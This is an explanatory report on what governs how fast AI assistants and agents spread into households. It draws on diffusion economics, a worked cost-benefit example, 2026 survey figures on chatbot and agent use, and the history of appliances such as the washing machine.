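# What determines how fast AI assistants spread into homes

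## What counts as adoption, and how a household decides

An AI assistant is software that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. Some assistants only converse. Others, which their makers usually call agents, can also make purchases or send messages for the user, and a few have bodies and can fold laundry. How fast assistants spread into homes is a separate question from how fast they improve. A company may show that its system can do a task years before many families use it for that task, or only weeks before if the system arrives as a phone update. The gap depends on what a household gains from the assistant and what it has to put in: money, the work of installing and maintaining the assistant, patience with its mistakes, and some loss of privacy. Economists have asked a similar question about earlier home products, especially the personal computer, and their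 models are a useful starting point.

### Three delivery routes

An assistant's delivery route into a home can be a phone or computer, a speaker or appliance, or a robot. These routes differ a good deal in what they require of the household.

On phones and computers, a current example is the dot, a personal agent from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In December 2026 OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists household uses such as catching an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looking for a better deal. A dot may also notice that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and start a refund request once the user approves. The household doesn't have to install any equipment, but it does have to connect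 the agent to the accounts that hold its bills and receipts.

Amazon brings its assistant Alexa+ into homes through speakers. In October it put a new version of its small speaker, the Echo Dot, on sale for $99.99, with a built-in hub for a smart home, meaning a home whose lights, locks, heating or appliances people can control over a network (Amazon, 2026). Many households don't need to buy the new speaker to use Alexa+. It is free to all members of Amazon's Prime subscription, who can use it through their Echo devices, their tablets, an app or the web, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). Amazon has a large installed base, meaning devices already in people's homes that can receive a new assistant by software update.

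The robot route has barely opened. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, in October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) gave the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. When NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which is called teleoperation. In early November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as upcoming and reported the chief executive's promise of robots in homes before the year ended. Some 1X employees had meanwhile found a use for the head alone. In a company video, a defective head on a shelf takes a spoken request for a film and finds one on the television. A head used this way is in effect a smart speaker, so the routes overlap.

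### From access to reliance

Reports about how many people "have" or "use" an assistant tend to run together four different stages.

A household has access when it could start using the assistant with a device and plan it already has. Prime members have access to Alexa+ whether or not anyone in the house has spoken to it, and the December announcement about dots was also about access. Activation or purchase requires someone to act, such as by setting up an account, connecting a calendar or buying a speaker. Regular use means that someone in the household uses the assistant at a stated frequency, such as every week. Reliance, the furthest stage, means that the household would have to reorganise if the assistant vanished. From here on, adoption means the move from access to regular use.

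Activation can take a minute for software, but for a robot this stage alone may last more than a year. The Robot Report noted that a buyer could reserve a NEO robot with a $200 deposit. The number of deposits therefore doesn't measure how many robots have been delivered, let alone how many are still used for tidying in their sixth month.

Published figures on adoption often don't show how many people regularly use AI assistants at home. Amazon says hundreds of millions of customers use "the new Alexa experiences" and talk to Alexa two to three times more. It gives neither a period nor a starting level, so this could describe a customer who went from one request a month to three. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reported more than 400 million users in a year for Amazon's shopping assistant. That total counts someone who asked one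 question all year the same as someone who asks daily, and the questions are about shopping, so it is weak evidence of how people use assistants to run a home. *AI moves into family life* (Axios, July 2026) cited a Lurie Children's Hospital survey in which 81% of parents had used AI to help with parenting tasks, but that figure would include parents who tried it only once.

Reliance is harder to count, because people may not notice it in themselves. Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf (2025), in *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion*, remark that households take such systems for granted until one breaks. A rough test is to ask who would have to do what if the assistant stopped tomorrow. Most people who look up recipes on a chatbot would probably use a search engine instead. Axios also describes a mother in a blended family with seven children whose AI agents shop for groceries, help run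 the homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork. If those agents stopped, an adult would have to take back hours of work, and the family would at least have to rearrange its week. Forecasts of how AI will change domestic life are mostly about families that rely on AI this much, and there are surely far fewer of them than account holders.

### Why the household is the unit

Companies measure adoption by counting customers or accounts. This may work well enough for an assistant on one person's phone, since that person can start and stop using it without asking anyone. It works less well for a kitchen speaker, and hardly at all for a robot, because one member of the household may buy the device, another may maintain it, and everyone may have to live with it. Daniel Zhang of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios that "the unit of impact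 is often the family, not the individual users".

Members of the same family can be at different stages of adoption. In an Ohio household that Axios mentions, the mother confided in Alexa, one teenage daughter talked regularly to ChatGPT, and the other daughter opened up only briefly to a mental health chatbot, which is closer to a trial than to regular use. A survey of users might count three adopters in this family, while a survey of households might count one.

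The work and the control are not shared evenly either. Martens and colleagues use the term digital housekeeping for installing apps, setting up devices and updating them. In the studies they review, the husband or father often does this work, and whoever does it may end up deciding the heating schedule or who can unlock the door. Sometimes a landlord or a service provider has control. Devices also create other chores, such as clearing the floor for a robot vacuum cleaner, and the studies suggest that this preparation often follows the traditional division of housework. But Martens and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Aagaard in which, in many households, everyone who wanted control of the devices had it. They report that in some homes a device's arrival led people to reconsider who does which chore and redistribute the work. Their paper is a commentary on existing studies and does not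 measure how common each outcome is, but it gives good reason to think that the buyer's enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether the household will still be using a device a year later, since a partner who never wanted it can unplug it.

The device also affects people outside the household who did not choose it, such as guests, cleaners and visiting children. These bystanders' interests count in the household's decision only as far as the household cares about them.

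### The adoption curve

Economists track a product's spread by plotting the share of households that have it against time. The resulting adoption curve is usually a stretched S, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. In *Measuring the Digital Divide*, a study of household demand for personal computers in the United States, Prince (2004) places the steepest point of the PC's curve in the 1990s. Ownership rose from 15% of households in 1990 to 60% in 2001.

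One explanation of the S-curve is that households value the product differently. Suppose each has a highest price it would pay, and most of these prices lie near the middle of the range, with a few very high and a few very low. If the actual price falls steadily, only a few enthusiasts buy at first. As it passes through the middle of the range, each further cut brings in many buyers, and by the end only a few reluctant households remain. Economists call this a rank or probit model. This can happen even if the price tag doesn't change. PC prices held fairly steady during the 1990s, Prince observes, but the machines improved so quickly that a given level of quality became far cheaper. Assistants can get cheaper in both ways. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited improved efficiency when it brought dots to a cheaper plan. A subscription that stays at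 $20 while the agent improves also gets cheaper in Prince's sense.

The other explanation is that people learn from earlier adopters. *Models of Technology Diffusion*, a literature survey by the economist Paul Geroski, describes this "epidemic" model as the one researchers use most. In this model, people are slow to adopt a technology because they don't know what it does or how to use it. If they learn this from people who already have the product, growth depends on meetings between adopters and non-adopters. Among 100 households with 5 adopters, there are 5 × 95 = 475 possible pairings of an adopter with a non-adopter. With 50 adopters there are 2,500, and with 95 there are 475 again. New adoptions are therefore rare at the start, when there are few adopters to learn from, and at the end, when few non-adopters remain.

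Both mechanisms can be at work in the same product, and both produce an S-curve, so the shape alone does not show which one matters more. The difference matters for forecasting because a price cut or a better model will bring in more households if the assistant is currently worth too little to them, but even giving it away may change little for a while if they have never seen it do anything useful. In the simplest epidemic model, the information eventually reaches everyone and everyone adopts. Where households differ in what they gain, adoption can level off at any height, because the product may never be worth its cost to some of them.

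The stage of adoption that a curve plots also matters. Prince's curve shows ownership, which was probably a fair sign of intended use because PCs were expensive. When an assistant arrives in a free update to devices people already own, having it is no longer such a sign. Access can jump to tens of millions of homes in a day, while regular use stays lower and grows at its own rate.

### The decision rule

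A single comparison can bring these considerations together. A household adopts an assistant when

benefit > price + set-up effort + upkeep + losses from failures + value of lost privacy

with every term measured over the same period. Benefit is mostly time saved, though it can include enjoyment or safety. Set-up effort is the one-time work of preparing the home and connecting the assistant to devices and accounts. First-time buyers also have a learning cost, the effort of finding out how to choose and use a new kind of product, and the rule counts it together with set-up. Upkeep is the recurring work of configuring, supervising, updating and repairing. Losses from failures cover the time and money that go into putting mistakes right. The last term is whatever the household would want in return for the privacy that it gives up.

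Few families do this calculation, but the rule is a way to add up the gains and losses. In an invented example, a household values its time at $15 an hour and is considering an agent that costs $20 a month. Set-up takes six hours, and upkeep and dealing with failures each take half an hour a week. The table gives the first year's balance for an agent that saves two hours a week and for one that saves one hour.

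| Over the first year | Two hours saved a week | One hour saved a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $1,560 | $780 |
| Subscription | −$240 | −$240 |
| Set-up | −$90 | −$90 |
| Upkeep | −$390 | −$390 |
| Failures | −$390 | −$390 |
| Balance before privacy | $450 | −$330 |

A household that would save two hours a week adopts the assistant if it values the lost privacy at less than $450. It only has to judge whether the loss is worth more or less than that, not name an exact sum. A household that would save one hour should decline even if it does not mind losing privacy at all. Leaving privacy aside, the break-even point is about an hour and 25 minutes a week.

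Price matters less in this example than one might expect. Even if the one-hour agent were free, the household would lose $90 in the first year, because upkeep and failures use up the whole hour it saves. The agent is also no more attractive to people whose time is worth more. At $30 an hour, the loss on the one-hour agent grows from $330 to $420, because it takes six more hours over the year than it saves. The two-hour agent saves 46 hours net, so the household's gain rises from $450 to $1,140. Small changes in how much supervision an assistant needs, or in how often it fails, can therefore change the decision for large numbers of households at once.

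The rule also explains how a purchase can fail to become regular use. A household may sign up expecting to save two hours and find that it saves one. By the second year the set-up work no longer counts, but another year would still leave the household $240 worse off, so it cancels or stops using the agent. The sum can also mislead when the gains and the work fall to different people. If one partner gains the two hours and the other does all the upkeep and correction, the household still comes out $450 ahead, but the second partner loses an hour every week and has reason to object.

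A household may delay adoption even when adopting now would leave it better off than never adopting. In Prince's model, a household compares the gain from buying a PC today with the gain from waiting a year for a better one. The $450 household could reasonably wait if it expected next year's agent to need half the supervision.

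## How fast earlier home technologies and chatbots spread

New technologies once took decades to reach most American homes, but more recent ones have taken much less time. AI chatbots have spread faster still, though how much faster depends on the starting date and the definition of use.

### Earlier home technologies

The figures for the early twentieth century are patchy. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies*, which covers 1860 to 2019, combines series from more than a dozen books, papers and surveys. For washing machines and refrigerators, the source changes in 1992 from an economic history study to Census Bureau data.

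Dated adoption shares are safer to use than ready-made counts of how many years a technology took to spread, so the table below uses them where possible. The 1920 shares come from the blog econlife (2014), and the computer shares come from Prince's study and P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time*. The Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012) puts the smartphone at 50% in 2012, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a recent figure for smart speakers. The remaining entries are less reliable because they come from an unsigned web page, Globechart's *Adoption Curves of Major Technologies*.

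The share of people or homes that had a technology in a given year often gives only an upper or lower limit on how long it took to spread. For example, 35% of families had electric lighting in 1920, 38 years after the first power stations opened, so electricity took less than 38 years to reach 10% and more than 38 to reach 50%. A dash means none of these sources gives a figure.

| Technology | Start date | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Source |
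|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882, first power stations | under 38 | over 38 | econlife: 35% in 1920 |
| Telephone | 1876, invention | – | 71 | Globechart |
| Refrigerator | about 1913, first home models | over 7 | 7 to 58 | econlife: 1% in 1920; P2P Foundation: 100% in 1971 |
| Washing machine | 1869, mechanical models | over 51 | over 51 | econlife: 8% in 1920 |
| Television | not stated | – | 26 | Globechart |
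| Personal computer | 1977, first ready-made home machines | under 13 | 15 to 24 | Prince: 15% in 1990, 60% in 2001; P2P Foundation: 20% in 1992 |
| Internet | not stated | – | 15 | Globechart |
| Smartphone | 2007, iPhone | under 5 | 5 | The Pietist Schoolman: 50% in 2012 |
| Smart speaker | 2014, Amazon Echo | under 11 | over 11 | Pew Research Center: 35% of adults in 2026 |

All of these figures measure possession, the purchase stage. The table leaves out Globechart's figure that electricity reached half of households in 30 years. That would mean 1912, but econlife puts the share at 35% in 1920.

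The choice of start date can change a figure as much as the data can. The washing machine's spread looks extraordinarily slow when counted from 1869, but the machines of that time had no electric motor. Counting from the first electric models, which appeared shortly before 1910, would take about 40 years off. Globechart's figure for the smartphone is eight years to reach 50%, while counting from the iPhone gives five. P2P Foundation's figure for electricity is 48 years to reach every household in 1956, so its count starts in 1908. Counting from the first power stations would give 74 years.

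Even allowing generously for such choices, the telephone spread much more slowly than the smartphone. *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* attributes the telephone's slow start to its need for wiring and notes that radio, which needed none, spread rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s. But not all recent products have spread quickly. Smart speakers are cheap and need only a socket and an internet connection, yet after 11 years about a third of adults have one. The kind of benefit also matters. Bowden and Offer found in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994) that entertainment appliances spread faster than housework appliances in the United States and Britain.

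### Epoch AI's comparison with ChatGPT

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with this history in *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It started from a chart by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig showing the share of US households with technologies ranging from electricity to the internet. It kept only the technologies that had passed 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, and worked out how many years each had taken to reach each level. It then fitted a trend line for each level to see whether newer technologies had reached it faster.

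The fitted time to reach 70% of households falls from about 40 years for technologies of 1900 to about 17 for those of 2000. The fitted time to reach 10% rises slightly, or stays flat when the fit also includes technologies that never reached 70%. In this data, therefore, newer technologies spread faster only after reaching 10% of households.

If the lines are extended to 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a technology introduced that year would reach 10% of households after about 8 years, 30% after 10.5, 50% after 12 and 70% after 13. Epoch AI estimated that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months later.

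Epoch AI calculated these two percentages from reports of ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers and the American share of visits to its website, not from a survey. For daily use in March 2025, the calculation was 160 million users × 15.7% ÷ 340 million people, or 7.4% of the population. The weekly figure of 30% looks too high. The same 15.7% of the 500 million users that Epoch AI lists for April 2025 is only 23% of the population. When Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2025 whether they had ever used ChatGPT, 34% said yes. If 30% were using it every week, nearly everyone who had tried it must still have been using it weekly. The American share of visits may have been higher in some months, and Pew did not ask teenagers, but it seems more likely that ChatGPT passed 30% some months later than Epoch AI estimated.

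The historical side of the comparison also has a problem, because it includes only technologies that reached 70%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this rule leaves out products such as the waffle iron. The same rule would exclude the smart speaker. The 13 years is therefore a forecast only for products that eventually reach 70%, and nobody could have known at ChatGPT's launch whether it would be one.

The rule probably also exaggerates the acceleration. Because the data ended in 2005, a technology from 1900 could take a century to reach 70% and still qualify, while one from 1985 had to do it within 20 years. This excluded slow technologies from recent decades, including the internet. A technology from 2000 could not have been observed taking 17 years by 2005, so that end of the fitted line is an extrapolation. Epoch AI judges that the selection does not substantially change its conclusions. This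 is probably right for ChatGPT, because the gap between two years and eight is so wide, but the downward trend is less certain than the fitted line makes it look.

Comparing the share of individuals who use ChatGPT with the share of households that had earlier technologies understates how fast ChatGPT spread. If 30% of adults use it, every home has two adults, and each partner's use is independent of the other's, then 51% of homes have at least one user (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51). Partners probably resemble each other, which would bring the share closer to 30%, but it could not be lower. Weekly use is also a stricter test than possession, since a household with a telephone counts even if nobody used it that week.

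The launch date is a choice here too. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI released its earlier model GPT-3, reaching 10% adoption would have taken just under four years instead of just under two. That is still half the time that the trend lines imply. Counting from the first language models would stretch the spread to decades. Epoch AI rejects this because models before about 2020 were so much less useful. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to counting the washing machine from 1869.

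None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap. But each home had to buy or wire up the earlier products, while people could use ChatGPT with the computers, phones and internet connections that households had acquired over the previous decades. Alexa+ similarly now reaches people through speakers that are already in the kitchen.

### The danger of extending the curve

If ChatGPT went from 10% to 30% in six months, it is tempting to work out when it would reach everyone else. The usual formula for an S-shaped adoption curve is the logistic function:

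s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share of people who have adopted by time t, L is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the time at which adoption reaches half of L. The formula can be rearranged as

ln(s / (L − s)) = k(t − m)

so the quantity on the left rises by the same amount every month. With a ceiling of 100%, it is ln(10/90) = −2.20 when the share is 10%, and ln(30/70) = −0.85 when it is 30%. That is a rise of 1.35 in six months, or 0.225 a month. At 50% the quantity is zero, so the remaining 0.85 takes a little under four months. By this reckoning half of Americans would have been using ChatGPT every week by about September 2025, and 90% by the summer of 2026.

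ChatGPT use grew more slowly than the curve predicted. A poll by Epoch AI (2025) and Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, put weekly use at 35% in late 2025, as aigazine reported. Edison Research at SSRS (2026) found 36% in February 2026, and Ipsos (2026) found 31% in March. By May the Edison figure had risen to 43%, according to PPC Land, which was still below the level the curve predicted for September 2025.

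One reason is that the calculation assumed a value for the ceiling. The curve has three unknowns, and two observations are not enough to determine them. Ceilings of 40%, 50% and 100% all fit the move from 10% to 30% exactly, but they lead to different forecasts. Six months after the 30% mark, the share would be 39% with a ceiling of 40%, 45% with a ceiling of 50%, and 62% with a ceiling of 100%. The late 2025 poll was closest to the 39% forecast, but a forecast made then with a 40% ceiling would also have been wrong by May.

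The forecast also depends on the starting figures. If the share after six months was 23% instead of 30%, the wait from there to 50% is just over seven months instead of just under four. An error of that size is easy to make when estimating users from website traffic.

ChatGPT is also only one brand, while the historical curves count every make of telephone or refrigerator, so it is fairer to compare them with all chatbots together. Edison Research at SSRS found that 52% of American adults were using some AI platform every week in February 2026, three years and three months after ChatGPT's launch. On the historical trend, reaching half of households would have taken 12 years. A forecast based on that trend would have been almost nine years too late, and one based on ChatGPT's early growth would have been at least several months too early.

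### Use of chatbots in 2026

No survey directly measures how many households regularly use an AI assistant to run the home. The nearest official figure comes from a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, in which 57% of adults lived in a household where someone had used AI at least once in the previous two months (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI*). The other surveys measure use by individuals. Pew Research Center questioned 5,119 adults in February 2026, and Ipsos questioned 2,021 in March. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report a May survey in *Human Purpose in Peril*, and Edison also has a new figure for May. The most recent figure for near-daily use, from August, is in Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*.

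| What the figure counts | Share of US adults | Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a smart speaker | 35% | Feb 2026 | Purchase | Pew Research Center |
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% | June 2025 | Activation | USAFacts |
| Ever use a chatbot | 49% | Feb 2026 | Activation | Pew Research Center |
| Used a chatbot or language model in the past week | 65% | May 2026 | Regular use, if weekly is enough | Edison Research at SSRS; Rainie and Anderson |
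| Use a chatbot daily | 24% | Feb 2026 | Regular use | Pew Research Center |
| Use AI at least six days a week | 19% | Aug 2026 | Regular use | Edelman |

Some of these survey results conflict. In February 2026, 49% of adults told Pew that they ever use a chatbot, while Edison found 52% using one every week, even though weekly users should be the smaller group. Pew's 24% for daily use is three times the 8% that Edelman reported for near-daily use in March. The surveys asked different questions, and some people who describe themselves as daily users may not have used a chatbot on six of the past seven days.

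People may also disagree about what counts as using AI. Ipsos asked those who had used Google's Gemini in the past week how they had reached it, and 47% mentioned a summary at the top of ordinary search results. Some of them had also opened the app, but others may have only run a normal search. Gemini's weekly share in the Edison survey rose from 25% in February to 38% in May, a much bigger gain than ChatGPT's, so part of the recent growth could come from search summaries.

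Changes within one series are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, and they all show increases. Weekly use in the Edison series rose from 52% to 65% in three months. A logistic curve through those two figures would reach 90% by about February 2027, but there is no more reason to believe that projection than there was with ChatGPT. Near-daily use in Edelman's series rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. That series is harder to extend into the autumn. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) covers a new wave from October, but the top answer is now "5 or more days" instead of six or seven, and Epoch AI warns that the new wording may affect the answers.

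Weekly use can also be very light. Among people who had used AI in the week before the Ipsos survey, 34% had used it on only one day. When asked about the day they used it most, 62% said they had done only one or two quick tasks. Only 6%, or about 3% of all adults, had used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily throughout that day. The 6% figure is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring reliance, and it includes people who relied on AI for their jobs.

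Much of the use is personal. Of the employed users in the Ipsos survey, 46% had used AI mostly for personal matters in the past week, 26% mostly for work, and 25% about equally for both. Rainie and Anderson found that, in May, 49% of adults without a job had used a language model in the past week, so work can't explain all of the use.

Most of this personal use seems to be asking questions. Pew found that 42% of adults ever use chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness, and 10% for emotional support. These uses concern the household, but they don't hand a chore over to the chatbot. Shopping comes closer to that. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reports that 26% of adults had used AI for shopping at some time as of July 2025, though this may only mean comparing products. In the Census Bureau survey, 4.5% reported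 using AI instead of hiring someone. In the Ipsos survey, 9% of AI users, or about 5% of all adults, had ever tried an agent that carries out tasks by itself.

### Personal agents since September 2026

The Ipsos figure for agents predates the first big consumer launch. On 8 September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released a personal agent called Muse, which can browse the web, send emails and book travel. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

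Muse reached 10 million activations in six weeks. That is under 3% of the two countries' population, but it is a quick start. ChatGPT had about 100 million users worldwide after two months, and about 16 million of them were in the United States if the American share was then the same 15.7% as in 2025. Muse grew at a time when people had other assistants to choose from. It is free for ordinary use, so households could sign up without deciding whether it was worth paying for.

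Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal company data from a few weeks after the launch, reported that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. If the account total was already near 10 million by then, over half of the people who had signed up were not using it in a given week, though that share would be smaller if the total was lower.

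The difference between the 3 million and the 4 million may matter more over time. Counting prompts works for a chatbot, which does nothing until someone types. But an agent that watches for a better price or sorts the post can be useful to a household in a week when nobody instructs it, and a count of prompts would miss that household.

Zuckerberg also said that shopping was the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of more than $200, and that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. People are evidently willing to let an agent spend money for them, which is a larger step than asking it for a recipe. But that average could reflect a few flights and televisions as easily as weekly groceries. The figures also come from Meta itself and cover the first six weeks of a free product, when many people are trying it out of curiosity.

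## What a household gains: time saved, entertainment and the option of paying someone else

Whether people keep using an agent such as Muse after the curiosity wears off depends largely on what they gain from it. In the decision rule, benefit means the improvement over what the household does now. An agent is worth more to a family that has to find its own plumber than to one whose landlord sends one. Some households already pay for help, and that option slowed the spread of the washing machine, even though its use seemed obvious.

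### Effort, time and attention

A device can make work easier without making it quicker. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) reproduces a comparison of sewing machines that the German economist Erna Meyer published in 1926. A treadle machine took much less effort than a hand-operated one but sewed no faster. Adding an electric motor raised the speed considerably. The paper also quotes a 1933 German book that praised electric cooking because it needed hardly any supervision. This meant the cook could leave the kitchen, even if dinner took as long as before.

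The worked example of the decision rule counted only hours, so it would assign no value to the treadle. This is a flaw in the example, because people do pay to avoid heavy or unpleasant work. But lighter work does little to help someone short of time, and waiting beside a machine takes up time even when there is almost nothing to do.

### Why entertainment spread faster

In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, Bowden and Offer find that entertainment appliances spread faster than housework appliances. They argue that households gave priority to radio and television because these met a compelling need, improved quickly and became cheaper. Radio and television also entertained the whole family, while a washing machine mainly helped the woman who did the washing, so households where her husband controlled the money were less likely to buy one. Housework appliances did not shorten domestic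 working hours until television took up much of people's time at home. People then seem to have watched more television until additional viewing was no more satisfying than housework.

Some housework appliances spread much faster than others. In a 1929 survey of 100 Ford workers, which Cowan (1976) cites in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, 98 had an electric iron and 49 had a washing machine. The refrigerator's spread is harder to explain, because it was expensive. In 1925 only 1% of American homes with electricity had a refrigerator, while 24% had an electric washer. By 1940 more homes had a refrigerator than a washer, although a refrigerator cost more than twice as much, according to Scott (2020) in *"Forced selling", domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*. The iron and the refrigerator each did the same job as the thing they replaced, but families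 with a washer often took back work they had been paying someone else to do.

Entertainment has not clearly been the leading use of chatbots either. In a February 2024 survey, 17% of American adults had used ChatGPT for entertainment, and 17% had used it to learn something new. Axios reports that teenagers use chatbots mostly for research and schoolwork, followed by fun and entertainment. One reason may be that a free chatbot does not compete with a television for the household's money, and the same app can tell a joke or explain a tax form. Bowden and Offer's pattern may be a better guide to speakers and robots, which people have to buy.

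### The washing machine and its rival

Nineteenth-century housewives liked laundry least of all their chores. Washing by hand meant carrying and heating about fifty gallons of water, then rubbing and wringing the clothes. The electric machines that appeared around 1908 took over most of the hard labour, but someone still had to feed each item through the wringer between stages of the wash, so the housewife had to "stand guard", as Cowan puts it. Commercial power laundries did the whole job. The housewife handed a bundle to the driver and got clean clothes back, which laundries advertised as a "three minute washday".

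Twenty years after the electric washer appeared, power laundries were still serious competition for it, even by the lower of two estimates of their customers. By Scott's figures, about nine million American families used power laundries in 1928, while 5.7 million homes had electric washers in January 1929. The nine million is a rough estimate, made by dividing $700 million of household laundry sales by $80, the average family's estimated yearly bill. A table in the same article puts laundries' 1929 receipts at only $526 million from all customers, excluding dry cleaning. If 60% of that came from households, as it did around 1939, the same division gives about four million families.

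How much a family gained from a washer depended on who did its washing before. Families who washed by hand, mostly blue-collar ones, avoided the hardest work, and salesmen considered them the best prospects. Families who used a laundry would save the bill but have to do the washing themselves. If machine washing took six hours a week, or 312 hours a year, a household that dropped an $80-a-year laundry service would save about 26 cents for each hour of washing, not counting the cost of the machine, soap or electricity. A 1940 trade article for salesmen estimated that about a quarter of the women who sent their washing out would not do it themselves even if they were given a machine.

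The laundries also help to explain why washer ownership varied little with income in a survey of 1935–36. In large southern cities, by contrast, refrigerator ownership rose from 16% of families on $750–1,000 a year to 68% of those on $5,000–7,500, and vacuum cleaner ownership rose from 8% to 83%. In *A Diffusion Model Incorporating Product Benefits, Price, Income and Information*, the most that someone will pay for a time-saving product depends partly on their wage, so high earners should be the most eager to buy washers, but they could also most easily afford to send their washing out.

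During the 1920s manufacturers relied on salesmen to overcome this resistance. The sales manager of Easy, one of the leading makers, said in 1927 that house-to-house selling produced 70–75% of its sales. Salesmen for Maytag, the market leader, offered to do a family's wash at home for free. Maytag expected that out of every six families who saw a demonstration, three would keep the washer while they thought it over and one would buy it. The other five would have seen what the washer could do, so lack of information was not the only obstacle. Some of them probably couldn't afford one.

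Selling at the door was also expensive. In 1937 an executive of the retailer Sears said the company could sell an own-brand washer for $89.50 that was as good as a branded one priced at $155, mainly because it took a smaller retail margin. As prices fell in the 1930s, shops replaced much of the door-to-door trade, and annual sales rose from 956,000 machines in 1929 to about 1.55 million in 1940, so price had evidently been keeping some buyers away too.

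Paying someone else to do the laundry was most common in the South. In a 1947 survey, 61% of urban families nationally had a washing machine, but only 36% in the South. Power laundries served 48% of families in the South, the largest share of any region, and 24% in the Midwest, the smallest. The Midwest also had the highest washer ownership, at 76%. Many white southern families, including working-class ones, paid Black laundresses, who had few other jobs open to them and earned very little. Scott also describes an attitude, which he traces back to slavery, that washing clothes was beneath a white woman's dignity. Poverty cannot fully explain the South's low washer ownership. Among families on $3,000–3,500 in the mid-1930s, 12% in large southern cities had a washer, against 37% in large New England cities, even though small homes held ownership down there. The effects of cheap labour and this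 attitude are hard to separate, since each supported the other.

The first fully automatic washer, which people could start and leave to run, came from Bendix in 1937, and affordable automatics followed in the 1950s. Scott says home washers finally displaced commercial laundries because of the automatic, helped by families' wish to keep their dirty washing private. But by 1940 more than 60% of homes with electricity already had a washer, and older types were still common in 1965. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2001) reports that among families in which the wife had no paid job that year, 63% had a non-automatic machine and 39% had an automatic one. For those with incomes of at least $8,000, the figures were 29% and 79%. Having to stand by the machine slowed the washer's spread but didn't keep it out of most homes.

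### Where the saved hours went

Greenwood and colleagues argue that appliances freed women from much of their housework and so allowed more of them to take paid jobs. They cite estimates that the average household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 hours in 1975. They also describe a 1945–46 study of 12 farm wives, which reported one of them, a Mrs Verett, in detail. Before her home had electricity, she took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load and 4.5 hours to iron it. Afterwards, washing took 41 minutes and ironing took 1.75 hours. The saving didn't all come from the new washer, because Mrs Verett also got a dryer, an electric iron and a water heater, and she had already been using a petrol-driven washing machine.

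However, Joann Vanek compared studies of how women spent their time and concluded in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) that women without paid jobs did as much housework as their counterparts had 50 years earlier. Employed women did less. Cowan cites Vanek's average of 53 hours a week for women without paid jobs between 1920 and 1970, and a 1928 Oregon study in which farm wives spent 61 hours on housework and town wives, who were more likely to have electricity, spent 63.4.

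Cowan's explanation is that the housewife's job grew. The number of paid servants fell from 98.9 per 1,000 people in 1900 to 58 in 1920, and unmarried daughters and aunts who had helped at home found jobs elsewhere. Mothers also took on more shopping and much more demanding childcare. Cowan thinks standards of cleanliness probably rose too, with families changing their sheets and underwear more often, but she concedes that she cannot prove it.

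Greenwood and colleagues reply that even if Vanek's figures are right, average hours fell, because employed women did far less housework and more women were taking jobs. *Housework now takes much less time* (Gershuny and Harms, 2016) also weakens Vanek's claim. It compares many of the original diaries behind the tables Vanek used with later ones, and finds that women's cooking and cleaning time kept falling, while more childcare and shopping offset part of the decline. Gershuny and Harms attribute most of the shifts to changes in behaviour, partly because of labour-saving technology, rather than to family size or women's jobs.

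Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks count as housework. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, points to a study by the economist Valerie Ramey that also includes childcare, shopping and family finances. On that definition, housework per person rose by two hours a week over the twentieth century. All these studies compare different periods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the machines. *Appliances and their impact* uses a 1997 Australian survey that recorded each home's appliances and the time spent on housework, and finds that domestic technology rarely reduced women's unpaid work. This evidence is more direct, but it has a weakness, because families with more washing to do have more reason to buy appliances.

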